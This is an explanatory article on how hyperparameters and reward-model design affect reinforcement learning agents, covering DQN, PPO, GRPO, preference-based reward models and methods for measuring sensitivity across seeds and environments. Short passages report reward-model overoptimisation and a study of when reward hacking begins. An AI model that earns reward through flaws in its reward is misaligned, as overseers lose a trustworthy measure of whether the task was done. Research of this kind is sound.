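# How training settings and reward-model design shape the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents

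## Reinforcement learning, reward models and the settings chosen before training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a stream of questions from users. In 2013 a deep neural network learned to play Atari games this way from raw pixels. Reinforcement learning is now also a standard late stage in training language models. An agent's behaviour depends on its task, its reward and many values that developers choose and the network does not learn, such as the size of each learning step or how often the agent tries something at random. These values are called hyperparameters, or settings.

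### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a small example. The agent reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns the reading into an action. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm then changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the agent acts again under the changed policy. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a rollout is an attempt sampled from the current policy.

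A single reward is a poor guide, because an action may pay off much later. In Atari games the delay can run to thousands of steps. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A value function predicts the return from a given situation if the agent follows its policy. An action-value function predicts the return if the agent takes a given action first and then follows its policy. The advantage is the action value minus the value, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average.

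Training depends partly on chance because the network starts from random weights, the policy samples its actions, and many environments are themselves random. A number called the seed fixes all of these random choices for a run. Two runs that differ only in seed can end very differently, so one run per setting is weak evidence of how well that setting works. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) ran every combination of settings in their study 200 times on each task.

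The loop also differs from ordinary machine learning because the agent produces its own training data. If the policy mostly moves the agent left, most of the new data come from the left side of the screen. The data then shift as the policy changes. This non-stationarity is one reason good settings are hard to find.

### Four methods

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), covers many families of algorithms, including value-based and actor-critic methods, methods that learn a model of the environment, offline learning and multi-agent learning. Four methods are enough to show how much the settings can differ.

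The deep Q-network (DQN) learns action values, which are estimates of the return from each possible action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave the network the last four screens of a game and had it output one estimate per action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it acts at random to keep exploring. It stores every step in a replay memory of the latest million frames and learns from random draws of 32 steps at a time. For each step drawn, it moves its estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value it assigns to the best next action. Drawing at random lets the agent use one step in many updates and breaks the strong correlation between consecutive frames. With the same settings on all seven games, the agent beat earlier methods on six and a human expert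 on three. Researchers later refined DQN, and an agent named Rainbow combined six of the refinements.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), described by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the policy directly. The agent collects a batch of experience, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and makes the good actions more likely and the bad ones less likely. It makes several passes over each batch before collecting a new one, which reduces the amount of experience it needs but can change the policy too much based on data from an older policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated-robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with that band averaged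 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the agent ended up much worse than random.

In offline learning, developers give the agent a fixed dataset of someone else's actions and their results, and it must find a good policy without trying anything itself. The network may overvalue actions that the dataset does not contain, and the agent cannot correct the error by trying them. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in a toy problem. An action is any number between −5 and 5, and the reward has two peaks, at −2 and 2. The data covered only actions between −3 and 0, and the network overvalued actions outside that range. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, the policy still settled on the peak it had data for. At 0.15, it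 spread across the whole range, moved toward the overvalued actions and lost both true peaks. The problem is artificial, but it shows that a small change in a setting can make learning fail when the agent has no way to check its estimates.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adapts PPO for language models. PPO normally trains a value network alongside the policy, which for a language model means a second network of similar size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the value network. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, a reward model or a checking program scores each one, and the group's average score replaces the value network's prediction. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, their scores are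 equal and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Whether a question is useful therefore depends on how good the model already is. *DeepSeekMath* also provides some evidence that fresh data helps. Its simplest comparison fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the current one. The two methods did about equally well early on, but continual sampling gave clearly better results later.

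### From pairwise judgements to a reward

In an Atari game, the score serves as the reward. Helpful answers and good summaries have no built-in score, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns these judgements into a score. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer a judge prefers. They then modify a language model to produce a single number instead of its usual output, and train it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.

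According to Lambert, the standard reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. This model treats the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by 2 points, it is about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. Training makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

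The reward model then replaces the environment's reward. The language model writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. To train InstructGPT, whose method many later developers followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

In language-model training, unlike in a game, an episode is usually one prompt and one answer, and developers usually set the discount factor to 1, so it has no effect. The policy starts as a capable language model, and training can damage its abilities. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the starting one. They choose the penalty's coefficient, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves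 it less free to increase its reward. A small value is risky because the reward model only approximates the quality of an answer. If the policy is optimised too hard, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

The most important change for settings is that developers now design the reward. Atari's game designers had already fixed the score, but the developer of a reward model chooses who judges, which network learns from the judgements and how long it trains. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. *DeepSeekMath* combined the two approaches by training a reward model on labels that came from checking whether answers were correct.

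### Where the settings act

A configuration is one complete choice of values for all the hyperparameters under study. A training recipe includes a configuration, the starting model, and the training tasks in their order. The settings fall into five groups according to the part of the training process they change.

| Where it acts | Typical settings | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | learning rate, batch size, weight decay | learning rate 0.0003 for simulated robots (Schulman and colleagues), 0.000001 for a language model (*DeepSeekMath*) |
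| Network | number and width of layers, activation function, normalisation | two hidden layers of 64 units (Schulman and colleagues) |
| Data collection and reuse | exploration rate, replay memory, passes over each batch, answers per prompt, length of training | ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over a million frames (Mnih and colleagues), 64 answers per question (*DeepSeekMath*) |
| Objective | discount factor, PPO's band, entropy bonus, KL coefficient | discount factor 0.99 (Schulman and colleagues), KL coefficient 0.04 (*DeepSeekMath*) |
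| Reward | clipping and scaling, weights of its parts, design of the reward model | every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1 (Mnih and colleagues) |

These categories overlap. The entropy bonus is part of the objective, but it works largely by changing which data the agent collects. Mnih and colleagues clipped the Atari rewards partly to help the optimiser, because scores differ greatly in scale between games and clipping made it easier to use one learning rate for several of them. However, clipping also left the agent unable to distinguish a large gain from a small one.

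The number of settings chosen before training has grown as new algorithms have been developed. Adkins and colleagues counted the settings of well-known algorithms, excluding those that describe the network. Q-learning, the 1989 algorithm on which DQN is based, has 3. DQN has 16 and Rainbow has 25. Among the methods that adjust a policy directly, A3C (2016) has 11 and PPO (2017) has 24. DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, has 41.

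Some of this growth comes from counting more kinds of settings. The table of Atari settings that Schulman and colleagues printed for PPO has ten entries. The count of 24 also includes settings from later discussions of how programmers implement the algorithm, such as reward scaling and observation clipping. Still, anyone who runs the program has to give each of them some value. Five candidate values for each of 24 settings would make about 60 million billion configurations. Adkins and colleagues tried five values for each of just four PPO settings, which already made 625 configurations.

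### The score and the manner

When researchers write that a setting changes an agent's behaviour, they may mean the score the agent reaches or how it reaches that score. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an agent's behaviour as its policy. The return summarises that policy in one number, and very different policies can have the same return.

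Hussing and colleagues used the same algorithm with three different seeds to train a simulated cheetah to run. All three policies performed well, but from an identical starting position one began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. To measure such differences, the researchers compared the action probabilities of separately trained policies in the situations that arise under those policies. Across 18 control tasks, two strong algorithms earned high returns, but their runs differed greatly from one another.

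A setting can change how an agent behaves while barely changing its return. The same researchers raised the weight on the entropy bonus wherever the agent's two value networks disagreed. With a well-chosen strength, this cut the differences in behaviour between runs by about two orders of magnitude at a comparable return. The strictest version lowered the return by roughly 5% for one algorithm and more than 10% for the other.

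Chance can also hide an effect on how an agent behaves, or make one appear where there is none. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. On a measure it calls behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages favour faithfulness, but a researcher with only one run of each could have concluded the opposite.

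Most sweeps, in which researchers train agents under many configurations and compare them, record only the score. Adkins and colleagues observe that benchmark performance is often the only measure used in the field. Their own measure uses the average return over the whole of training, while Obando-Ceron and colleagues rank settings by final performance. This choice can change which algorithm ranks first. When Schulman and colleagues compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 by reward over the last hundred episodes.

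*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained robot arms on a reward based mostly on success, with small penalties for large, jerky or fast movements. Moderate changes to these weights hardly affected performance, but a success rate does not measure how smoothly the arm moves, which is what the penalties are meant to improve. Some recent work does focus on how a model earns its reward. *SimHack* (2026) varies the learning rate, the number of rollouts, the prompt order and the model size, and tracks when reward hacking begins, meaning when a model starts to earn high reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

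## How sensitivity to settings is measured

### The sensitivity curve

The simplest way to measure how much a setting matters is to train agents at several values of it, keep every other setting fixed, and plot average performance against the value, which gives a sensitivity curve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, explains how to read one. If the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, almost any value in that range will do. If performance is good only within a narrow range, the algorithm will probably be hard to tune for a new task. The learning rate often gives a curve with a single hump, because agents learn too slowly at small values and training becomes unstable at large ones.

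The shape of the curve also depends on which values the researcher tries. If the best result lies at the end of the range, better values may lie beyond it. If the values are far apart, a sharp peak may only mean that the researcher tested one good value and skipped those near it. A sweep can also reveal more than the best value. For example, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far an agent relies on the rewards it received over many steps rather than its own predictions of value. A sweep of λ might show that results peak at 0.9 and become erratic near 0.

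The length of training matters too. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, trained PPO agents to defend a small simulated network. It compared the default settings of a popular software library with three alternatives, which changed the learning rate, the discount factor or PPO's band, and trained 20 agents for each configuration. After 2.5 million steps, the four configurations had reached very different scores. The agents with a changed learning rate or discount factor were still improving, while the other two groups had levelled off, so longer training could have changed the ranking.

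A sensitivity curve covers one setting in one environment and is hard to extend to more. Two settings require a surface, and ten are too many to plot together. Researchers could draw a separate curve for each setting, but each curve would hold only for the values at which they had fixed the other settings. They could also draw a separate curve for each environment, but Adkins and colleagues point out that there is no established way to combine these curves.

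One alternative is to draw whole configurations at random and measure how much performance varies among them, or how often it is good. This varies every setting at once but samples few of the possible combinations. Adkins and colleagues also object that practitioners do not choose their settings at random, so the result is a poor guide to how a tuned algorithm behaves. Other measures rate each setting separately. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses each setting's share of the total rank correlation with the score, and the THC score of Obando-Ceron and colleagues measures how consistently a setting's values rank across conditions.

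### How many seeds are enough

Each point on a sensitivity curve is an average over runs with different seeds, but few agents may perform close to that average. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents with the same settings on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The average return was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250.

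Rare failures are even easier to miss. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs ended very badly. A researcher who trains ten agents has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no such failure. The average will then be too high, and DQN will look more consistent than it is. Estimating the average accurately took about 30 runs here. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

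Researchers usually report their uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The textbook formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, which these results often do not. The bootstrap avoids that assumption. Given the results of ten runs, a computer draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages. The method cannot account for a type of failure that never occurred in the ten runs.

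A confidence interval also describes only the average. With enough runs, its width shrinks towards zero, however much individual agents differ. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend a tolerance interval when the behaviour of each agent matters. This is a range that contains the results of a stated share, such as 90%, of all the agents the algorithm would produce, with a stated level of confidence. A developer who plans to deploy a single trained agent needs a tolerance interval.

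In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how far relying on a few runs had misled researchers. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which agents get only 100,000 steps of practice. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, so they drew small groups from their 100 runs to see what papers with so few runs might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a difference of up to 20%.

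"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, drops the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores cannot dominate it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. The paper estimated uncertainty by resampling runs separately within each game. The resulting intervals were accurate from about ten runs but too narrow with three.

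Dropping the lowest quarter of scores can hide rare failures. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN occasionally fail disastrously in nearly every environment they tried, with some agents learning to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. An interquartile mean taken within one environment would discard those agents, so a configuration that fails in one run out of ten could look as good as one that never fails. The measure works better across a large set of games, where it limits the influence of games that are trivial or almost impossible.

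For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds a claim requires. The standard deviation between runs of the same configuration was about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher comparing two configurations needs 16 seeds for each to establish a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points, and about 99 for 2 points. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The calculation works only with the spread between separate training runs, and using the spread between prompts in a single test gives a meaningless answer.

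In environments that a program generates, a score depends not only on the seed but also on which maps the agent meets and on chance during the test, so running more seeds does not remove all the noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimated these sources separately and found that a common judgement about whether an agent had acquired a skill mostly reflected noise from the test. In that case, researchers need more test episodes. Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing the seeds in advance does not help either, because the result might not hold with other seeds and the chosen ones may favour one algorithm.

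Papers vary widely in how thoroughly they measure sensitivity to settings. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the confidence intervals in *CRAX*, a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, narrowed as they added seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they settled on ten. McFadden and colleagues examined 66 cybersecurity papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that 58% did not analyse variation between training runs and 32% gave no hyperparameters. Readers cannot judge how sensitive an agent is from published results with these omissions.

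### One number for several environments

Adkins and colleagues designed their measure for a researcher who cares about a particular set of environments. They call an algorithm sensitive if it needs different settings in each environment to do well, and insensitive if it does well in all of them with the same settings.

Average returns are not comparable between environments. Among the results they list for PPO, one configuration earned 2,312 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, while another earned 33 on Swimmer. To put the environments on a common scale, they collect all the results in an environment, from every algorithm and configuration, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles. The normalised score of configuration h in environment e is then:

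Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here p(e, h) is the configuration's return, averaged over training and seeds, and p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles. These percentiles correspond to scores of 0 and 1, so a few results score below 0 or above 1. Adkins and colleagues preferred percentiles to the lowest and highest results because the extremes vary more between experiments.

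The sensitivity of an algorithm, Φ, is the difference between two averages:

Φ = averageₑ [ maxₕ Γ(e, h) ] − maxₕ [ averageₑ Γ(e, h) ]

The first term is the average score when the developer picks the best configuration separately for each environment. The second is the average score of the best single configuration used everywhere. Suppose that three configurations have these normalised scores in two environments:

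| Configuration | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A developer who tunes for each environment uses A in the first and B in the second, and averages 0.9. If the developer must make one choice for both, C has the highest average, 0.7, although it is not the best in either environment. The sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, the part of the tuned score that depends on tuning for each environment.

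This number does not measure how much work the tuning takes, since an algorithm might need new values for one setting in each environment or for a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore added a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of settings that a developer, starting from the best fixed configuration, must adjust per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

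In the example, 95% of 0.9 is 0.855. If A and B differ from C only in the learning rate, adjusting that one setting gives the full 0.9, and the dimensionality is 1. Suppose instead that A differs from C only in the learning rate, B differs from C only in λ, and changing both at once does badly. Adjusting the learning rate alone gives 0.9 in the first environment but leaves 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.8. Adjusting λ alone also gives an average of 0.8. Since 0.8 is below 0.855, the developer must tune both settings, and the dimensionality is 2, although the sensitivity is still 0.2.

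### Normalisation in PPO

Adkins and colleagues used these measures to test the common belief that normalisation makes PPO easier to tune. Many versions of PPO normalise some quantity during training, meaning that they rescale it to a standard size. The reasoning is the same as for clipping Atari rewards, in that one learning rate and one entropy coefficient might work everywhere if the advantages always have a similar size.

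The researchers compared plain PPO with six variants. Three rescaled the advantages. One of these used the average and standard deviation of each minibatch, and the other two used the gap between high and low returns, one with a lower limit on that gap and one without. A fourth compressed the value network's targets with symlog, a logarithm-like function. The last two rescaled the agent's observations.

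The sweep covered the learning rates of the policy and value networks (both from 0.00001 to 0.1), the entropy coefficient (from 0.001 to 10) and λ. Testing 625 configurations of seven versions of PPO on five simulated robots, with 200 seeds each, took over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. Performance rose by more than sensitivity with batch normalisation, but by less with the other two. Symlog lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity slightly, although the researchers suggest that the five tasks may not have differed enough in reward size for it to be useful. Normalising observations had little effect on performance and may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. No variant clearly raised performance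 while also reducing sensitivity.

Advantage normalisation improved PPO, but part of the improvement depended on retuning for each robot. A benchmark table that lists only tuned scores would not show this.

The second measure separated variants that looked alike on the first. The two variants that used the gap between returns had both gained more sensitivity than performance, but the one with a lower limit did better when the developer tuned only a few settings. The most useful single setting to tune was λ for plain PPO and the learning rate of the value network for these two variants. For some variants the score levelled off after three settings were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each additional setting.

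### How the choice of experiment changes the result

An algorithm's measured sensitivity depends on the environments in the study. Suppose the example above had a third environment, so easy that A, B and C all scored 0.9. The tuned average would still be 0.9, but C's average would rise to 0.77, and the sensitivity would fall from 0.2 to 0.13. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could add easy environments to make an algorithm look less sensitive, though normalising the scores partly offsets this. They checked their result by leaving out each robot in turn. The exact values changed, but the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. This is reassuring for these five robots, but they are fairly similar to one another, so the check doesn't show what would happen with Atari games or language models.

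The measured sensitivity also depends on the grid of values tried, and leaving out a value can raise or lower it. If the researcher had not tried C, the best fixed configuration would have been B, with 0.65, and the sensitivity would have been 0.25. Without A, the tuned average would have been 0.8 and the sensitivity only 0.1. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) gives a similar warning about offline learning. Its results varied more with the learning rate than with another setting, but the two were searched over different ranges, so the comparison holds only for the values in that search.

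The treatment of diverging runs is another weak point. Adkins and colleagues excluded configurations in which training diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the others over the runs that did not diverge. A configuration that diverged in 8% of its runs therefore received no penalty. That risk makes an algorithm harder to use for a developer who can train only once.

Noise can also inflate measured sensitivity. Sensitivity cannot be negative, because a developer who tunes for each environment can always use the best fixed configuration in all of them. If every configuration were equally good, the true sensitivity would be zero, but different configurations would score best in different environments by chance, making the measured value positive. This effect should be small with 200 seeds but could be large enough to matter with three or five.

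Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, applied the measure in about 27,000 runs on 14 tasks. They studied soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns action values from a replay memory and has an entropy bonus, as well as six SAC variants and PPO. They criticise the measure because it is an absolute difference, which favours algorithms that score poorly even when tuned. An algorithm whose score falls from 0.4 to 0.25 without tuning for each task has a sensitivity of 0.15. One whose score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 has a sensitivity of 0.2 and looks worse, although it loses a much smaller share of its score.

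They therefore divide the sensitivity by the tuned score. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, the result was 0.38 for PPO, 0.18 for SAC and 0.14 for the best variant, which learned from longer stretches of stored experience. That variant had about the same absolute sensitivity as SAC but a clearly higher tuned score, so their sensitivity differed only on the relative measure. The comparison with PPO is less certain because the researchers centred their search on a configuration tuned for SAC, and they acknowledge that moving the centre can change how the algorithms rank.

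Because the measure uses only the best configurations, it also ignores how easy they are to find. An algorithm with one excellent configuration and 624 useless ones would have a sensitivity of zero if the same one were best everywhere. Kleuker and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs, over randomly drawn configurations, that reach each level of performance. On the continuous tasks, their best variant had the highest share at every level, so the two approaches agreed. A related measure is the share of configurations that perform close to the best one.

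Normalisation raises a different problem, because a score of 1 means only that a configuration did well compared with others in the study. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids this by generating control problems whose best possible result is known. Sensitivity can then be measured by how much the shortfall from that optimum varies between problems. One experiment compared two versions of PPO that differed only in their optimiser, the method that turns errors into changes to the network. Each version was trained on its own set of 80 problems, and the variance of the shortfall was 2.6 times as large for one as for the other. The F-test used to establish this difference assumes that results follow a bell curve, so the strength of the evidence depends on how skewed the shortfalls were.

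### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Choosing the best-scoring configuration also creates a bias. If a researcher tries 100 configurations that are equally good, one will get lucky seeds and appear to be the best. If results follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs and five seeds per configuration, the apparent winner is expected to score 0.05 to 0.06 above its true average. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. It grows with the number of configurations tried, so an algorithm can appear to improve just because someone searched longer.

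Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured what happens when tuned agents meet new seeds. They used three automatic tuning methods. Random search tries configurations at random. DEHB tests many configurations in short runs and continues with the promising ones. PB2 trains several agents side by side and can change their settings during training. The tuners worked on two simple control tasks, and the researchers then trained new agents with the chosen settings on seeds that the tuners had not used. These were the average results after tuning on one seed, where lower numbers are better:

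| Task and algorithm | Tuning method | Tuning seed | Test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, PPO | Random search | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot, PPO | DEHB | 71 | 341 |
| Acrobot, PPO | PB2 | 305 | 354 |
| Pendulum, SAC | Random search | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum, SAC | DEHB | 112 | 151 |
| Pendulum, SAC | PB2 | 78 | 841 |

Every result was worse on the test seeds than during tuning. DEHB had the best tuning score on Acrobot, but that score became almost five times as bad. On Pendulum, PB2 scored best during tuning but by far the worst on the test seeds. Tuning had fitted the settings to chance features of particular runs.

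Tuning on more seeds helped in some cases. Random search on Acrobot improved from 137 to 99 on the test seeds when it used three tuning seeds, but DEHB got worse there, from 341 with one seed to 465 with five. Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three seeds generally lowered test performance, and they suggest that averaging over seeds makes the search harder. But the evidence for a limit at three is weak, because repeated tuning runs gave very different results. For random search on Pendulum with five seeds, the average test score was 398 with a standard deviation of 486.

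Eimer and colleagues tested a range of values for the settings of DQN, PPO and SAC, using five seeds for each value. Nearly every setting mattered, because the worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Average results changed fairly smoothly from one value to the next, which should make tuning easy. The results of individual seeds followed a much less regular pattern, and some runs of a poor configuration beat the best runs of a better one. The researchers therefore think that variation between seeds is probably a greater obstacle to tuning than the way performance changes with the settings.

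Patterson and colleagues recommend dividing the random seeds into two groups before the experiment begins. The researcher decides which settings to search, how many runs to use and how to score them, then tunes on the first group. Only the chosen configuration runs on the second group, and only those results go into the comparison. Every algorithm needs the same amount of tuning and the same test seeds. Otherwise a new method may win because its creator tuned it more. In one of their examples, a simple new agent seemed far better than DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft until they tuned DQN for that task as well.

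Running the winning configuration on fresh seeds gives a fair estimate of its performance, but not of whether it was the right choice. If the first stage used only ten seeds per configuration, it may have missed a better one, and 100 more runs of the winner would not reveal the mistake. Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the first-stage runs many times and choosing a winner each time. If the winner keeps changing, the choice is uncertain. These winners are still scored on the same runs used to select them, so a separate test remains useful.

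*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends developing an algorithm on one set of environments and comparing it with others only on a different set. Similarly, for each task, Kleuker and colleagues chose the configuration that did best on all the other tasks and measured how well it did on that task. On continuous tasks, their best variant of SAC kept about 75% of its tuned score, while PPO lost more than half.

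## Which settings matter most in large sweeps

### Ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets

One of the largest sweeps so far was in offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, published in September 2026, Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time. Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from continuous control tasks, such as running, opening a door with a robot hand or steering through a maze, where actions are amounts rather than button presses. Some of the algorithms learn action values, while others mainly imitate the actions in the data.

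For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 configurations. They drew some at random and chose others with a search method that favours settings close to those that did well in earlier trials. They tested every policy for 100 episodes. A score of 0 matches the return of a random policy, and 1 matches the average return in the dataset.

To rate the settings, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each setting and the score, separately for each algorithm and dataset. This number, ρ, compares the order of the configurations by one setting with their order by score. It is 1 if a higher value always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and near 0 if there is no trend. Each setting's share is then:

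sₕ = |ρₕ| / Σⱼ |ρⱼ|

If three settings have correlations of −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

Most algorithms depended mainly on one to three settings, but which ones often changed with the dataset. On Atari, the learning rate had the largest share for all five algorithms in the test. In continuous control, the leading setting differed between algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it works | Leading setting |
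|---|---|---|
| BCQ | considers only actions similar to those in the data | discount factor |
| CQL | lowers its value estimates for actions the data lack | threshold of the term that lowers them |
| ReBRAC | penalises departures from the actions in the data | strength of the penalty on the policy |
| Decision Transformer | predicts the next action from recent history and a target return | number of hidden units |
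| ACT | predicts several actions at once | learning rate |
| VQ-BeT | predicts several actions from a learned set of codes | learning rate |
| Diffusion Policy | turns random noise into a sequence of actions | number of diffusion steps |

A developer who tuned only the learning rate would therefore miss the most influential setting for several algorithms. These rankings are averages over datasets, so the most influential setting can differ on a particular dataset. For ACT, the action horizon (how many predicted actions the agent carries out before predicting again) mattered more than the learning rate on five datasets, including one kitchen task and two humanoid robot tasks.

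The shares are limited as a measure of importance because they show how a total divides between settings, but not how large the total is. Correlations of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same shares as the example above. On Atari, the learning rate had a median share of 56% for CQL and 39% for BCQ, but the median correlations were 0.66 and 0.23. BCQ's learning rate had a large share of a small effect because BCQ barely learned on Atari, and even its better configurations typically scored 0.05.

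Chance also makes the effects look more concentrated than they are. For VQ-BeT, the top three of 12 settings had 74.5% of the total. Omi and colleagues compare this with the 25% that three settings would have if all 12 were equal. But they picked the top three after seeing the results, and even if no setting had any effect, chance correlations would give the top three about half of the total. The comparison with 25% therefore overstates the concentration, though 74.5% is still well above half.

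A rank correlation can also be low for a setting that strongly affects performance. If performance peaks in the middle of the setting's range and falls off equally on both sides, the correlation is close to zero. Learning rates often follow this pattern, so rank correlation may understate their importance.

The result probably did not depend on the search ranges. When the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of runs at the edges of the ranges, the same setting still ranked first for every algorithm.

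### What tuning changed

In this sweep, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, or 83% when outlying configurations were excluded. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so choosing between two good configurations requires many seeds, although avoiding a bad one is fairly easy. This helps explain why Eimer and colleagues saw chance as such an obstacle to tuning.

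Tuning also changed which algorithm looked better. Omi and colleagues ran the original programs for five algorithms on 49 datasets, using the settings their creators recommended or the closest published ones. With these settings, BCQ scored higher than IQL, which learns values without estimating them for actions outside the data, but after tuning, IQL scored higher. Simple imitation, which earlier comparisons often placed near the bottom, ranked in the middle in continuous control after tuning. On Atari, a version of it that first discards the less successful episodes ranked first.

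The number of trials needed depends on whether the aim is to find a good agent or to compare algorithms fairly. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stops at 25 trials may therefore have strong agents but misidentify the best algorithm. On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

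Tuning is especially awkward in offline learning. Omi and colleagues scored each trial by running the policy in its environment, but people often choose offline learning because such tests are slow, expensive or dangerous. Good default settings are therefore valuable. The researchers derived theirs by taking the best 10% of trials from each of many environments and using the median value of each setting. They then tested these defaults on 25 environments left out of the calculation.

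Across six algorithms, the defaults of a popular software library gave an interquartile mean of 0.47, the new defaults gave 0.70, and full tuning gave 0.93. The new defaults gave half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

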